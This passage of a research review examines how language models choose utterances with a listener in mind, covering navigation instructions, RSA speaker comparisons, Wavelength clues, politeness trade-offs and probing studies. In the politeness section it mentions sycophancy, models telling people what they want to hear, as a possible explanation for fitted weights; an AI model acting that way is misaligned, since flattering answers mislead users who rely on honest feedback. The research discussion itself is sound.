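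One route went down a flight of stairs and ended by a dining table. The Transformer alone generated an instruction to stop at the bottom of the stairs. When an ensemble evaluated its candidate instructions, the chosen one was to "wait by the dining room table and chairs" instead.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Of the nine combinations of speaker and listener model, only the LSTM with ten recurrent VLN-BERTs improved significantly at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Two others, including the one with the best result, passed only at p < 0.1, a threshold that about one comparison in ten would pass by chance if listener models made no difference.

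Success rates were also mixed. The study's abstract reports an 11% gain in success rate. In the published figures, which cover the ensemble of recurrent VLN-BERTs, only GPT-2, the weakest speaker, gained about that much, rising from 36.0% to 46.7%, or eight more successful walks out of 75. The LSTM gained four, and the Transformer lost two, falling from 54.7% to 52.0% although its path similarity rose. With one walk for each of the 75 routes, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of almost six percentage points, so the changes for the LSTM and the Transformer could easily be noise.

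With the same ensemble, people followed the LSTM's instructions more accurately, but their rating of how easy the instructions were to follow fell slightly, from 3.3 to 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Someone who goes to the wrong room without realizing it has no reason to rate the instructions as hard to follow.

Zhao and colleagues report a remaining gap of 17.9 points between their best speaker and human writers, which appears to be a slip. The original gap was 21.6 points and the best listener model reduced it by 7.9, which leaves 13.7. The 17.9 figure is the gap for the LSTM with the EnvDrop-CLIP ensemble, in the neighboring column. In slides for a talk about the study, they state that the gap shrank by 36%, which agrees with 13.7.

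All the test routes were in buildings that also had training routes, so the speakers and the machine followers had already seen descriptions of the same rooms. In a new building, the base speaker would probably propose worse instructions and the listener model would probably judge them less accurately, but the experiment did not measure by how much.

### Human text and machine text

Ten state-of-the-art machine followers closed only about a third of the gap that human judgment seemed to close completely. Zhao and colleagues blame a mismatch between training and use, the same problem that worried Fried and colleagues. The followers were trained on instructions written by people, but as listener models they have to evaluate machine-written instructions, which may be wrong, ungrammatical, or phrased in a way no person would choose.

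To measure how much a listener model differs from a person, the researchers gave both the same instruction and calculated the similarity between their walks. This comparison does not use the intended route, because a good listener model should go wherever the person goes, even if that is the wrong place.

| Instructions written by | VLN-BERT | EnvDrop-CLIP | Recurrent VLN-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
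| Humans | 65.4 | 47.2 | 65.0 |
| GPT-2 | 43.1 | 31.6 | 39.9 |
| LSTM | 50.0 | 43.7 | 49.3 |
| Transformer | 52.1 | 41.5 | 51.9 |

Agreement fell whenever a machine had written the instructions, and it fell most for GPT-2. Zhao and colleagues argue from this that a model that is better at following human instructions may not be a better listener model. They recommend testing listener models on machine-written text.

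The recommendation is sensible, but unfamiliar wording is only one possible cause of the drop. Vague instructions could also cause it, because everyone who reads them has to guess, and two people would follow them differently. GPT-2's instructions were the hardest for people to follow, so they probably required the most guessing. Having a second person follow each instruction would separate the two explanations by showing how much people agree with each other, but only one person followed each instruction in this study.

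Agreement with people is also a doubtful measure of how useful a listener model is. EnvDrop-CLIP agreed with people least in every row of the table, yet ten EnvDrop-CLIP followers produced the best speaker in the study. A listener model only needs to rank instructions well, and a follower that often gets lost may still get lost less often with the clearer of two instructions.

The speaker models are outdated by 2026 standards. The largest has 124 million parameters, and their scores don't indicate how well a current model would direct someone through a house. The mismatch is less dated, because it recurs whenever a program that learned to judge language from human writing judges a machine's writing.

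### Pointing out doubtful phrases

Machine-written instructions can also be wrong about the building, for example by sending people past a reception desk that isn't there. A listener model might catch such an error, since a simulated follower would get lost too. Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé (2023), in *Hallucination Detection for Grounded Instruction Generation*, instead trained a model to directly detect references to objects or actions that don't fit the route.

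The researchers then built the detector into HEAR, a system for human users (Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé, 2024, *Successfully Guiding Humans with Imperfect Instructions by Highlighting Potential Errors*). They inspected 40 instructions written by the system's speaker. About a fifth of the phrases naming an object or a direction were wrong, and two-thirds of the instructions contained at least one wrong phrase.

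HEAR highlights up to three suspicious phrases in an instruction. A user who also doubts one of them can click on it and see three suggested corrections. The system collects possible replacements (about 48 on average for a room or an object and six for a direction) and ranks them with two trained models. One estimates whether the phrase needs replacing or deleting, and the other estimates how well each replacement fits the route.

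In a test with 80 users, HEAR raised the success rate by 13% and reduced the average distance from the destination by 29%, compared with showing the instruction alone. Part of the benefit came from persistence. Users could press a button to check whether they had arrived, and those who received hints made more attempts before giving up.

Like a bounded pragmatic speaker, HEAR proposes candidates and scores them, but it scores how well they fit the route, not how a reader would interpret them. "Wait by the two chairs" may be true of a room with two pairs of chairs, so a detector of false statements would not flag it, even though a reader could not tell which pair to wait by. HEAR makes up for this by leaving the final choice to the user, who can see the room.

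The detector's training data also partly addresses the mismatch problem. The researchers introduced errors into human instructions by swapping one room for another, reversing directions, or inserting a sentence from elsewhere. The detector therefore learned from incorrect instructions, which the machine followers in the earlier study had rarely seen. Human instructions with added errors still differ from machine-written ones, but the 80 users did better with the resulting detector.

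### Whether people draw the inferences a machine expects

Full directions require little inference from the reader. A pragmatic speaker can instead leave out whatever the listener can infer, but this only works if the listener is willing to infer it. People may be less willing when the speaker is a machine. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, cite an experiment in which people read an ambiguous message less pragmatically if they believed it came from ChatGPT than if they believed it came from an adult. The same people rated ChatGPT's pragmatic ability highly.

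Das and colleagues tested the question under time pressure. Participants watched a grid of 24 changing numbers, six for each of four delivery drones, and had to click on any number that crossed a danger threshold. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. Before each scene, participants read a briefing that covered either 75% or 30% of the problems to come. A voice assistant helped them during the scene.

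For 56 of the 114 participants, the assistant announced problems in full, as in "drone 3, battery low", and in the order they occurred until its speaking time ran out. The other 58 had an assistant based on the Rational Speech Act model. It estimated what the participant believed, updated this estimate as the scene went on, and planned a whole sequence of alerts to make those beliefs as accurate as possible. If the briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery, this assistant might say only "battery low" and use the saved time to report something else.

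Participants with the planner caught 85.8% of the problems, while those with the full announcements caught 78.5%. Nearly all the advantage came from scenes with a thin briefing, where the figures were 86.0% and 74.5%. After a thorough briefing, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Participants also called the planner helpful in more scenes (93% versus 84%) and did not find the task more demanding.

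Short alerts, which left something out, rarely misled people. The first click after one was correct 92.7% of the time, whereas someone relying on the words alone would have been right 29.0% of the time. The omissions did require some thought, since people needed about 0.6 seconds longer after the end of a short alert than after the end of a full one. But short alerts took 1.1 seconds less to say, so people still reached the right number half a second sooner, measured from the start of the alert.

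The comparison with 29.0% overstates how much inference took place. The numbers were on the screen throughout, so a participant who heard "battery low" could click whichever of the four battery readings was below the threshold, without remembering anything from the briefing. Das and colleagues have better evidence that prior knowledge mattered. Among the numbers an alert might refer to, those a participant already expected to become critical had 58% higher odds of being clicked first, after controlling for the value displayed.

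It is also unclear how much the short alerts contributed to the overall result, because the planner differed from the other assistant in what it reported and when, as well as in how briefly. The planner announced 94% of the problems that the briefing had left out, against 38% for the other assistant, which used much of its time on things people already knew and had none left for problems that arose late. A third assistant that spoke in full sentences but skipped whatever the briefing had covered might have done nearly as well. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their results support the planner's policy as a whole and do not show that the omissions were the cause.

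The participants had good reason to trust the planner's omissions. In the study's cover story, a mission control center had given the participant and the assistant the same briefing, so each knew what the other knew. The people who read ChatGPT's messages less charitably had no such assurance, which may explain why the two experiments had different results.

The planner's listener model was also accurate by design, unlike those of the navigation speakers, because the experimenters wrote the briefings and told the planner what was in them. A real assistant would have to guess what its user had noticed and still remembered, and would sometimes leave out a word the user needed. Das and colleagues propose varying the accuracy of that guess in a later experiment, to find how inaccurate it can be before people can no longer fill in what the machine leaves out.

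## Comparisons of language models' choices with speaker models

A speaker model and a language model both assign a probability to every utterance on a list, so researchers can compare the two without looking inside the language model. They write down the speaker model's equation, decide what its listener knows, compute the probability of each utterance, and check the results against the language model's probabilities or choices. Unlike the self-listener argument, which fits every language model, a speaker model can fail this test, because the researchers fix the listener before they see what the language model does.

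### Ranking descriptions of furniture

Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, made an early comparison of this kind with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They used 2,940 reference games, each with seven pieces of furniture that differed in size, color, type and orientation. The prompt listed the objects in words and told the model to describe one of them as briefly as possible. Jian and Siddharth then compared the probability Llama gave to each possible description with the probability from an RSA speaker:

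S₁(u | z) ∝ [ L₀(z | u) / length of u ]^α

This is the usual RSA speaker with the logarithm of an utterance's length as its cost. A description twice as long gets the same score only if it makes the literal listener twice as likely to pick the right object.

The formula needs a list of utterances and a definition of literal truth, and the study tried two of each. One list held the descriptions to which Llama gave the highest probability, 88,310 in total. A program built the other list, of 298,200 descriptions, by combining features of the objects and writing "thing" where it left out the type. One definition of truth was a rule that a description is false of an object if it mentions a feature the object lacks. The other was the probability that Llama would answer "yes" when asked whether the description fitted the object. The rule agreed with human labels 99.9% of the time, and Llama's answers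 agreed with them 97.3% of the time.

| Definition of literal truth | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.303 | 0.736 |
| Llama's own answers | 0.291 | 0.606 |

Llama and the RSA speaker ordered the descriptions fairly similarly, as measured by rank correlation, which considers only the order of the scores. But this agreement mostly disappeared among Llama's top candidates, the descriptions it was likely to produce, where the rank correlations ranged from about −0.25 to 0.50. Jian and Siddharth concluded that they had no clear evidence that Llama was a good pragmatic speaker.

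A model could reach the higher correlations just by ranking true descriptions above false ones. The program's list covers all seven objects, so many of its descriptions are false of the target and get an RSA score of zero. Suppose a list has 30 true descriptions, each with a different RSA score, and 70 false ones. A model that ranked every true description above every false one, but ordered each group at random, would have an average rank correlation of 0.78 with RSA, even though it would not favor the more informative of the true descriptions.

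Llama's ranking of its top candidates hardly followed how well a listener would understand them, which suggests that a language model's own probabilities are a poor substitute for a listener's judgment. The experiments with machine-written directions showed the same weakness.

However, a language model that matches this RSA speaker poorly may still match people well. If length is counted in words, a one-word description that fits two objects scores as high as a two-word description that fits only the target. Human speakers often mention more than they need to, and the study collected no human descriptions for comparison. The conclusion was the same for all six values of α tested between 0.2 and 3. Within a single game, changing α could not have changed the rank correlation, because α does not affect the order of the scores.

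### How the list of alternatives affects the result

Adding plainly false descriptions to the list raises the correlation, because both speakers reject them. Keeping only the model's favorites lowers it, because they are all fairly good and differ little, just as height is a poor predictor of skill among professional basketball players. Both figures are valid, but the first measures whether the model can tell usable descriptions from unusable ones, while the second measures whether it can pick the best of several usable ones, which is what a bounded pragmatic speaker needs its listener model for.

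Other details of the set-up matter too. Jian's (2024) master's thesis on the same comparison, *Analysing the Communicative Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, reports a linear correlation of 0.203 and a rank correlation of 0.342, less than half the highest figure in the paper.

Researchers can use a language model to generate the list of alternative utterances instead of writing it by hand. *(RSA)^2* (2025), which models how listeners understand figurative language, draws 50 alternatives for each situation from a language model and uses the model's probability for each one as its prior. But when the model under test also supplies the alternatives, the test measures pragmatic capability and misses failures to find good utterances, because the model isn't penalized for those it never proposes.

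### Clues on a scale

The party game Wavelength can test both capabilities because players can say anything. One player sees a number between 0 and 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot (0) and cold (100), and gives a short clue so that another player can guess the number. In *On the Same Wavelength?*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned the game into a test with 50 pairs of opposites and two target numbers for each. They collected clues and guesses from 708 people. For the number 70 on the hot–cold scale, the best human clue was "early winter", and people who read it guessed 76 on average.

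The comparison covered 13 language models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As listeners, the largest models guessed almost as accurately as people did. The guesses of the best model in each family typically correlated above 0.9 with people's average guess, although the models' guesses varied less than people's.

Qiu and colleagues tested the models as speakers in three ways. In the first two, they asked the model for a clue, either directly or after reasoning step by step. In the third, they took 32 candidate clues and multiplied the model's probability of producing each clue by the probability that the same model, acting as a listener, would guess the right number from it. They then drew a clue with probability proportional to its product. This method applies the product form of the bounded pragmatic speaker to a limited set of candidates.

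The table gives the average distance between the guess and the target for clues from the open model Qwen3 32B. Lower numbers are better.

| Guesser | Direct | Direct, with listener model | Reasoning | Reasoning, with listener model | Human clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.2 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| People | 15.5 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 9.0 |

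The explicit listener model improved the clues much more than step-by-step reasoning did. For example, when the target was 60 on a scale from short to long, Qwen's direct clue was "jeans", and people guessed 84. With the listener model, its clue was "novella", and they guessed 49. The best human clue, "Hollywood movie", led to an average guess of 59.

This is better evidence about the self-listener than the furniture study provides, because the same network is both speaker and listener. When Qwen was used again as an explicit listener, the average error of human guessers fell by almost a quarter. This step would have changed little if Qwen's direct clues already reflected everything it could predict about a listener.

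The table also shows that a listener model helps less when it differs from the real listener. Adding the listener model to direct clues reduced the error by 6.7 points when Qwen was guessing but by only 3.6 points when people were. Qwen guessed more accurately from its own best clues than from human ones, while people guessed more accurately from human clues. Testing with only Qwen as the guesser would have made Qwen's clues look better than people's.

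The human clues set a high standard because several people wrote clues for each target, and the researchers kept the one that other people understood best. This is best-of-N sampling with human listeners, so the comparison doesn't show how Qwen would do against one ordinary player.

As listeners, the models gained little from RSA, and the quality of the alternative clues made hardly any difference. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models' first guesses were too confident for further reasoning to change them. The models may also have already been making pragmatic inferences, since their written reasoning often covered other clues the speaker could have given.

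### Language models inside a model of the speaker

Wavelength's third method builds a speaker from two uses of one language model to get better clues. The same construction can serve as a theory of how people speak. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) presents a version called SAGE. Comparisons usually treat the language model as the thing to explain, but SAGE uses it to supply parts of an explicit cognitive model. Language models called "proposers" generate alternatives, "evaluators" judge them, and "selectors" choose among them by fixed rules.

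In the first of three case studies, GPT-3.5 had to describe a target scene so that a reader could tell it apart from one, four or eight others. Each scene had six features, such as the color of the wall and the size of the object, and the other scenes differed from the target in at most two. The simplest SAGE speaker used GPT-3.5 to generate ten descriptions of the target without showing it the other scenes. It then used GPT-3.5 again to judge which scenes each description was true of, and applied a rule to pick the description that was true of the target and of the fewest other scenes.

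This method is close to the sampling form of the bounded pragmatic speaker. It did worse than directly asking GPT-3.5 for a distinguishing description, with one worked example in the prompt, probably because its search missed good descriptions. "A small red ball" doesn't identify a scene if another scene differs only in the color of its wall, and a proposer without access to the other scenes will mention the wall only by chance. A second version took the most informative candidates and asked GPT-3.5 to add a detail, for up to five rounds. It did better than the direct request when there were four or eight other scenes, which suggests that building on promising candidates can find descriptions that a single batch of samples would miss.

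The evaluator was less reliable. With four other scenes, the program often had a fully distinguishing description after one round, according to a human annotator, but kept adding details because GPT-3.5 had misjudged what was true of each scene.

The other two case studies concern listeners. One used sentences such as "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die", which suggests an unusual or indirect killing because "killed" would have been simpler. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 almost always chose the ordinary interpretation. The SAGE model generated other ways to describe each situation, checked whether any was simpler than the speaker's words, and chose the unusual interpretation about 80% of the time. It did worse than direct prompting on plain sentences such as "Black Bart killed the sheriff", interpreting about 80% of them correctly, while GPT-3.5 was almost always right when asked directly.

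The last study tested a wider range of implicatures, using new questions that 285 people also answered. The SAGE model checked which of Grice's maxims a speaker seemed to have broken and proposed reasons why. It was more accurate overall than asking the language models directly, but the improvement came from the weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, rather than GPT-4o.

Across the studies, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that language models were good at proposing alternatives but less reliable at evaluating them. Human raters found the proposed sentences about as natural as hand-written ones for the same situation, but the models' judgments of truth and complexity depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. In the navigation experiments, the candidates were also adequate and the selection among them poor. The parallel is loose because SAGE's evaluators mostly judged whether a sentence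 was true or simple, while a listener model has to predict how someone will interpret it.

### Trading honesty against kindness

Speakers often want more than to be understood correctly. Someone whose friend has baked a terrible cake may want to be truthful, to spare the friend's feelings, and to come across as both honest and kind. Cognitive scientists had extended RSA to cover such cases and fitted it to people's choices. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted the same model to language models:

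S₂(u | s) ∝ exp( α × [ ω_inf × log L₁(s | u) + ω_soc × V(u) + ω_pre × log L₁(φ | u) ] )

Here s is the number of stars, from one to five, that the speaker thinks the cake deserves. The first term rewards utterances from which the listener can infer s. The second rewards flattery, because V(u) is the average number of stars the listener would infer. The third rewards utterances that make the speaker appear to have a particular balance of goals, φ, which runs from 0 (only kind) to 1 (only informative). The weights ω_inf, ω_soc and ω_pre add up to 1.

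Suppose the cake deserves one star, and the speaker can say that it was "terrible" or "not amazing". A listener who hears "terrible" infers one star with probability 0.8 and 1.2 stars on average. The figures for "not amazing" are 0.3 and 2.2. If we leave out the third term, a speaker with weights of 0.8 on information and 0.2 on kindness scores "terrible" at 0.06 and "not amazing" at −0.52, and so prefers "terrible". With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the scores are 0.63 and 0.84, so the speaker prefers "not amazing".

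In the experiment, language models read short scenes about cakes, poems and presentations and chose from eight responses: "terrible", "bad", "good", "amazing" and their negations. The researchers used separate yes-or-no questions to establish what each model took the responses to mean, then inferred the weights that best explained each model's choices. They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no reasoning, a small reasoning budget and a medium one, using prompts that asked for informative feedback, kindness, both or neither.

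With no stated goal, models that reasoned projected a more informative image. Their φ was 0.23 higher with a small reasoning budget and 0.21 higher with a medium one. Some of this difference could come from other changes between versions, because the comparison used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o as the models without reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini as the models with it.

Stated goals moved the models' φ in the expected directions, and much further both ways than they moved people's. People's φ was 0.49 when they tried to be informative and 0.37 when they tried to be kind.

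When the prompt asked for kindness, the models' fitted weight on looking good (ω_pre) rose, but their weight on the listener's feelings (ω_soc) was low. Murthy and colleagues had predicted that sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, would produce this pattern. The interpretation is attractive but uncertain, because kind words can result from either a low φ with a high ω_pre or a high ω_soc, and the fit has to estimate how much each contributed.

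The same method can track how a language model changes during training. Murthy and colleagues trained two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on two sets of preference data with two training algorithms, for eight runs in all. The speaker model's weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama throughout. Preference data that emphasized following instructions and truthfulness raised this weight in both models, while data that emphasized harmlessness raised the weight on kindness. Neither dataset made the two models converge, so the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback.

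All these reasoning models date from the first half of 2025. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) describes a test by Zhao and Conwell in which pairs of models, including the slightly newer GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, played a repeated game of describing abstract shapes. The models did not develop shared descriptions as pairs of people did, but Zhao and Conwell did not fit a speaker model to the models' choices.

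### Politeness with and without a menu

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, show how much the eight responses shape these results. They first gave language models the same kind of menu and compared their choices with people's. The rank correlation was 0.75 for GPT-4o, 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at most 0.17 for the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Like people, Llama-3.3-70B favored "wasn't terrible" over "was bad" when it had to be both informative and kind about a poor performance.

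However, people spread their choices over several responses, while the models nearly always gave the same one in a given situation. Varying the speaker's background in the prompt did not change this. The models also sometimes softened their feedback when instructed only to give information.

Zhao and Hawkins then removed the fixed list of options and had 156 people and three language models write freely about the same scenes. Only 35 of the 1,248 responses (2.8%) used the negated adjectives that had been prominent in the first experiment. A speaker model fitted to choices from the list therefore explains a wording that speakers rarely choose when they can use their own words.

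Other people compared the free responses and preferred the models' to the humans' 66% of the time. But the models relied more than people did on hedging and indirectness, even where people preferred compliments and expressions of interest. Readers' approval is evidence that a response works, but not that the model arrived at it as a person would.

*Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* used an artificial language to separate the effects of success and recent exposure on politeness. The most successful form was not the one that speakers had recently seen most often. People favored the more successful form but drifted toward recent usage, while language models followed their instructions almost entirely. In bounded pragmatic speaker terms, people's choices looked like a compromise between a base speaker shaped by habit and a judgment of what would succeed, and language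 models' choices showed little sign of this compromise.

### What a good fit shows

Before interpreting fitted weights, researchers usually check that the method can recover known ones by simulating a speaker with those weights and fitting the model to its choices. Recovery may fail because different parameter values can produce the same choices. In the cake example, a speaker with a weight of 0.4 on information and an α of 4 says "not amazing" 70% of the time. So does a speaker with a weight of 0.3 and an α of 2.05, who cares more about kindness but chooses less consistently. Data on more utterances and more star ratings can distinguish these two speakers, but the full model also requires estimates of φ and ω_pre.

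Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the model's complexity may make reliable inference difficult, and they do not report a recovery simulation. Instead, they checked that the fitted weights predicted held-out choices. The mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn weights. An error of 0.03 means that the predicted probability of a response was typically off by about 17 percentage points, while the average probability of the eight responses is 12.5%. The fitted weights clearly carry information, but random weights are easy to outperform.

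The polite-speech model, as fitted to language models, treats all eight responses as equally easy to produce. If a language model says "not bad" simply because the phrase is common in its training text, the fit can only attribute this to a wish to be kind or to look good. A more demanding rival model would include a base speaker, which gives each response its own base probability, measured in a situation where nobody's feelings are at stake. This would show how much of the apparent kindness came from the language model's general tendency to use certain phrases.

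Some speaker models are so flexible that a good fit is little evidence for them. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* points out that RSA can match almost any result in a simple reference game if researchers fit both α and a rate of random errors. Suppose a speaker can choose a word that identifies the object, a word that also fits another object, or a false word. With an α of 2.9 and 15% random choices, RSA predicts that 80%, 15% and 5% of speakers will choose these words, respectively. With an α of 0.58 and 75% random choices, it predicts 40%, 35% and 25%. By adjusting these two settings, researchers can exactly fit any other result that ranks the three words in the same order. In the paper, the researchers limited this flexibility by assuming in advance that high error rates were unlikely.

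The researchers also used a test that even a flexible model can fail. Their 302 participants played 100 versions of one game, which differed in colors, shapes and textures but had the same logical structure. RSA made the same prediction for every version, and people's choices were consistent with this. GPT-3.5's probabilities varied considerably between versions, but people's choices did not vary with them. The researchers averaged GPT-3.5's results over all versions in three ways. All three averages matched human speakers, but only one matched human listeners. That one counted how often each type of answer ranked first, ignoring the margin.

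## Evidence on whether language models contain a listener model

A language model can choose the same words as a bounded pragmatic speaker without predicting how a listener will interpret them. It may have learned from human writing which words people use in which situations. Comparing outputs with a formula, as the studies of RSA do, does not distinguish this kind of learning from predicting a listener's interpretation. Researchers have therefore looked inside the networks and tested whether a model that can judge utterances well uses that ability when it produces its own.

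### What would count as a listener model

In a captioning program that ranks its drafts with a second network, that network is a separate listener model, and its scores determine the caption. Without it, the captions are still fluent and true but no longer distinguish similar pictures.

The same tests apply to a single network. If it contains a listener model, some identifiable activity inside it should carry information about how a listener would interpret an utterance. Changing that activity while the network generates text should change the text. Disabling it should make the text harder to understand as intended, without making it less grammatical or accurate.

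In the desk game, a speaker who means the red chair says "red" a third of the time and "chair" otherwise. If the base speaker has no preference between true words, removing the listener model should raise the frequency of "red" to a half. The speaker should still never say "yellow", because knowing the chair's color doesn't require a listener model. If it starts saying "yellow", the experimenter has damaged something more general than the listener model.

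A network could fail these tests and still speak well. Training may have stored the results of reasoning about listeners as habits, so that the network speaks without predicting how a listener will interpret its words.

### Disabling the units that respond to other minds

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, asked whether language models use the same internal machinery for theory of mind and for pragmatics. Across 48 open models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than general language tests did. These results fit the idea of shared machinery, but more capable models tend to do better at both kinds of task anyway.

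For more direct evidence, the researchers borrowed a method from brain imaging. Neuroscientists find the regions involved in theory of mind by comparing brain activity during stories that require it and similar stories that don't. In a story that requires it, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and readers must say where Tom will look first. In a matching control story, a bus route's departure time changes, and readers must say what the old printed schedule shows. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first requires thinking about someone's beliefs.

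GPT-5 wrote 1,400 such stories, based on materials from earlier brain studies. They covered beliefs and desires, irony and deceit, economic games, and moral responsibility. The researchers compared the activity of each unit in a network (one of the numbers that a layer passes on) between the two kinds of story, just before the model answered. They selected the units with the largest reliable differences, up to 1% of the total, and set them to zero. As a control, they set to zero an equal number of units whose activity differed least. They tested 20 models from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families on tasks that the intact models performed above chance.

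| Comparison | Estimate (log-odds) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on theory of mind | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Extra loss compared with control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Loss on pragmatics | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Extra loss compared with control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Loss on general language tests | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Loss on pragmatics minus loss on language tests | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

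Disabling the selected units harmed both abilities more than disabling the control units did, which supports the idea that the two abilities share some units. But the extra harm was small. A model with 70% accuracy on pragmatics would fall to about 63% without the selected units and 65% without the control units, so most of the damage came from disabling units of any kind.

Hanna and colleagues warn that setting units to zero can harm a model's performance in ways unrelated to what those units do. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the choice of units made less difference when more were disabled. Disabling the 0.5% of units most involved in grammar reduced performance by 5.3%, compared with 1.0% for random units. With 5% of units disabled, the reductions were 15.2% and 12.7%.

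It is also unclear whether the damage was specific to pragmatics. Tsvilodub and colleagues had predicted a larger loss on pragmatics than on general language tests, but the interval for the difference includes zero. The language tests showed no credible loss, though their interval includes a loss as large as the one on pragmatics.

Even clear damage to both theory of mind and pragmatics would not prove that the shared units represent other minds. Thirteen of the models were also tested on entity tracking, which here meant remembering which box held which object. Disabling the units selected with the belief stories or the game stories harmed entity tracking at least as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. The units may therefore help a model keep track of where things are in a story, which is useful for working out where Tom will look but doesn't require representing Tom's mind.

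The stories about irony and deceit are the closest to communication, but disabling the units identified using these stories did not cause the predicted extra drop in performance, which Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling. All their tests were multiple choice, so they show how models interpret situations but not whether the same units matter when a model decides what to say.

### Information that a model has but does not use

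Another method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a network's internal activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues used probes on two small models processing false-belief stories. The probes could separately decode what the main character believed and what was true. A listener model needs this separation because listeners often don't know what the speaker knows.

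A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe predicted how firmly an agent favored one next action with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used only length. When the researchers altered the activity the probe had read, they could not reliably make the agent take the action they intended. They caution that the activity may still affect behavior in some other way.

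Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether language models contain a listener model and whether they use it. In each message, a user shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Both versions end with the same words, and only an earlier sentence indicates what the user wants. A probe identified the wish perfectly in all six models, even with phrasings it had not seen in training. When the user only implied the wish, for example by mentioning that the object was a birthday present or was going in a portfolio, accuracy was still 87% to 95%.

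Three of the six models nevertheless often offered feedback to people who wanted only recognition. Qwen2.5-3B withheld feedback from these people 65% of the time. The figure rose to 98% when Kwon added a fixed pattern to the network's activity as it wrote, to push it towards recognition, and to 93% with an explicit instruction instead. The model evidently had information about what people wanted and could use it, but often didn't.

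However, the intervention also suppressed criticism that users had asked for, reducing it from roughly 80% of replies to 10% in two of the models. The probe again worked for a different pair of wishes, to have a difficulty heard or to have it solved, but adding the corresponding pattern had no more effect than adding random ones. Kwon's results concern how well a model understands the user, whereas a listener model would also have to predict how the user will take each possible reply.

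### Judging better than speaking

If a model can predict how listeners will interpret utterances but doesn't use those predictions when it speaks, it should judge utterances better than it produces them. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared the two abilities on the same material. They call judging an utterance's appropriateness "listening" and producing an utterance "speaking".

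One of their tasks tested small German words that carry assumptions. In English, for example, people say "the sun" because there is only one, and "a sun" sounds wrong even though it isn't false. The models acted as speakers by choosing between two words to fill a gap, and as listeners by judging whether a completed sentence was appropriate. Ten of the 14 models did better as listeners than as speakers.

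| Model | Judging | Choosing a word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 98% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% |

The gap was clearest where the right word was "the". Most models recognized that "a" was wrong there but often chose it anyway. Where "a" was right, many chose it almost every time. Sieker and Zarrieß attribute this to a default preference for "a", which may come partly from copying an earlier "a" in the prompt.

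This is how a base speaker would behave without a listener model. Suppose the base probabilities are 0.9 for "a" and 0.1 for "the", while the model's judgment scores them 0.05 and 0.95. A speaker that ignores the judgment says "the" 10% of the time, and one that follows the product form says it 68% of the time. But strongly skewed base probabilities can hide a listener model that the speaker does use. If they are 0.99 and 0.01, with the same judgment scores, the product form gives "the" only 16% of the time.

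GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite gap. They always chose the right word but misjudged some of the completed sentences. Their base speakers may have learned the convention so well that they needed no check.

### Other explanations for the gap

Some of the gap in the other two tasks comes from how the study measured it. One task used questions with a false assumption, such as how old the current king of France is. Mistral-7B challenged the assumption in only 2% of one set of its answers but scored 33% as a judge, which is about what random guessing among the judge's three labels would score. The judging prompt also stated the false assumption, whereas a speaker had to notice it unaided.

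In the third task, models either judged whether a conclusion followed from some statements or supplied a missing color to make it follow. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51% as a judge and 3% as a speaker, but random guessing would score about 50% on the judge's true-or-false questions. GPT-5 was perfect in both roles, but no other model scored above 56% as a judge. Some low scores also came from answers that the scoring program could not read.

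People show a similar gap between understanding and production. Sieker and Zarrieß cite a study of more than 100,000 children in which understanding generally came before, and exceeded, production. Listeners can often work out a meaning from context, while speakers have to find the words. The gap therefore doesn't show that a speaker lacks a listener model, or even that the speaker never consults one.

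Better evidence comes from using a model's own knowledge to evaluate its output. In *On the Same Wavelength?*, Qwen's clues improved when the same network also scored them as a listener.

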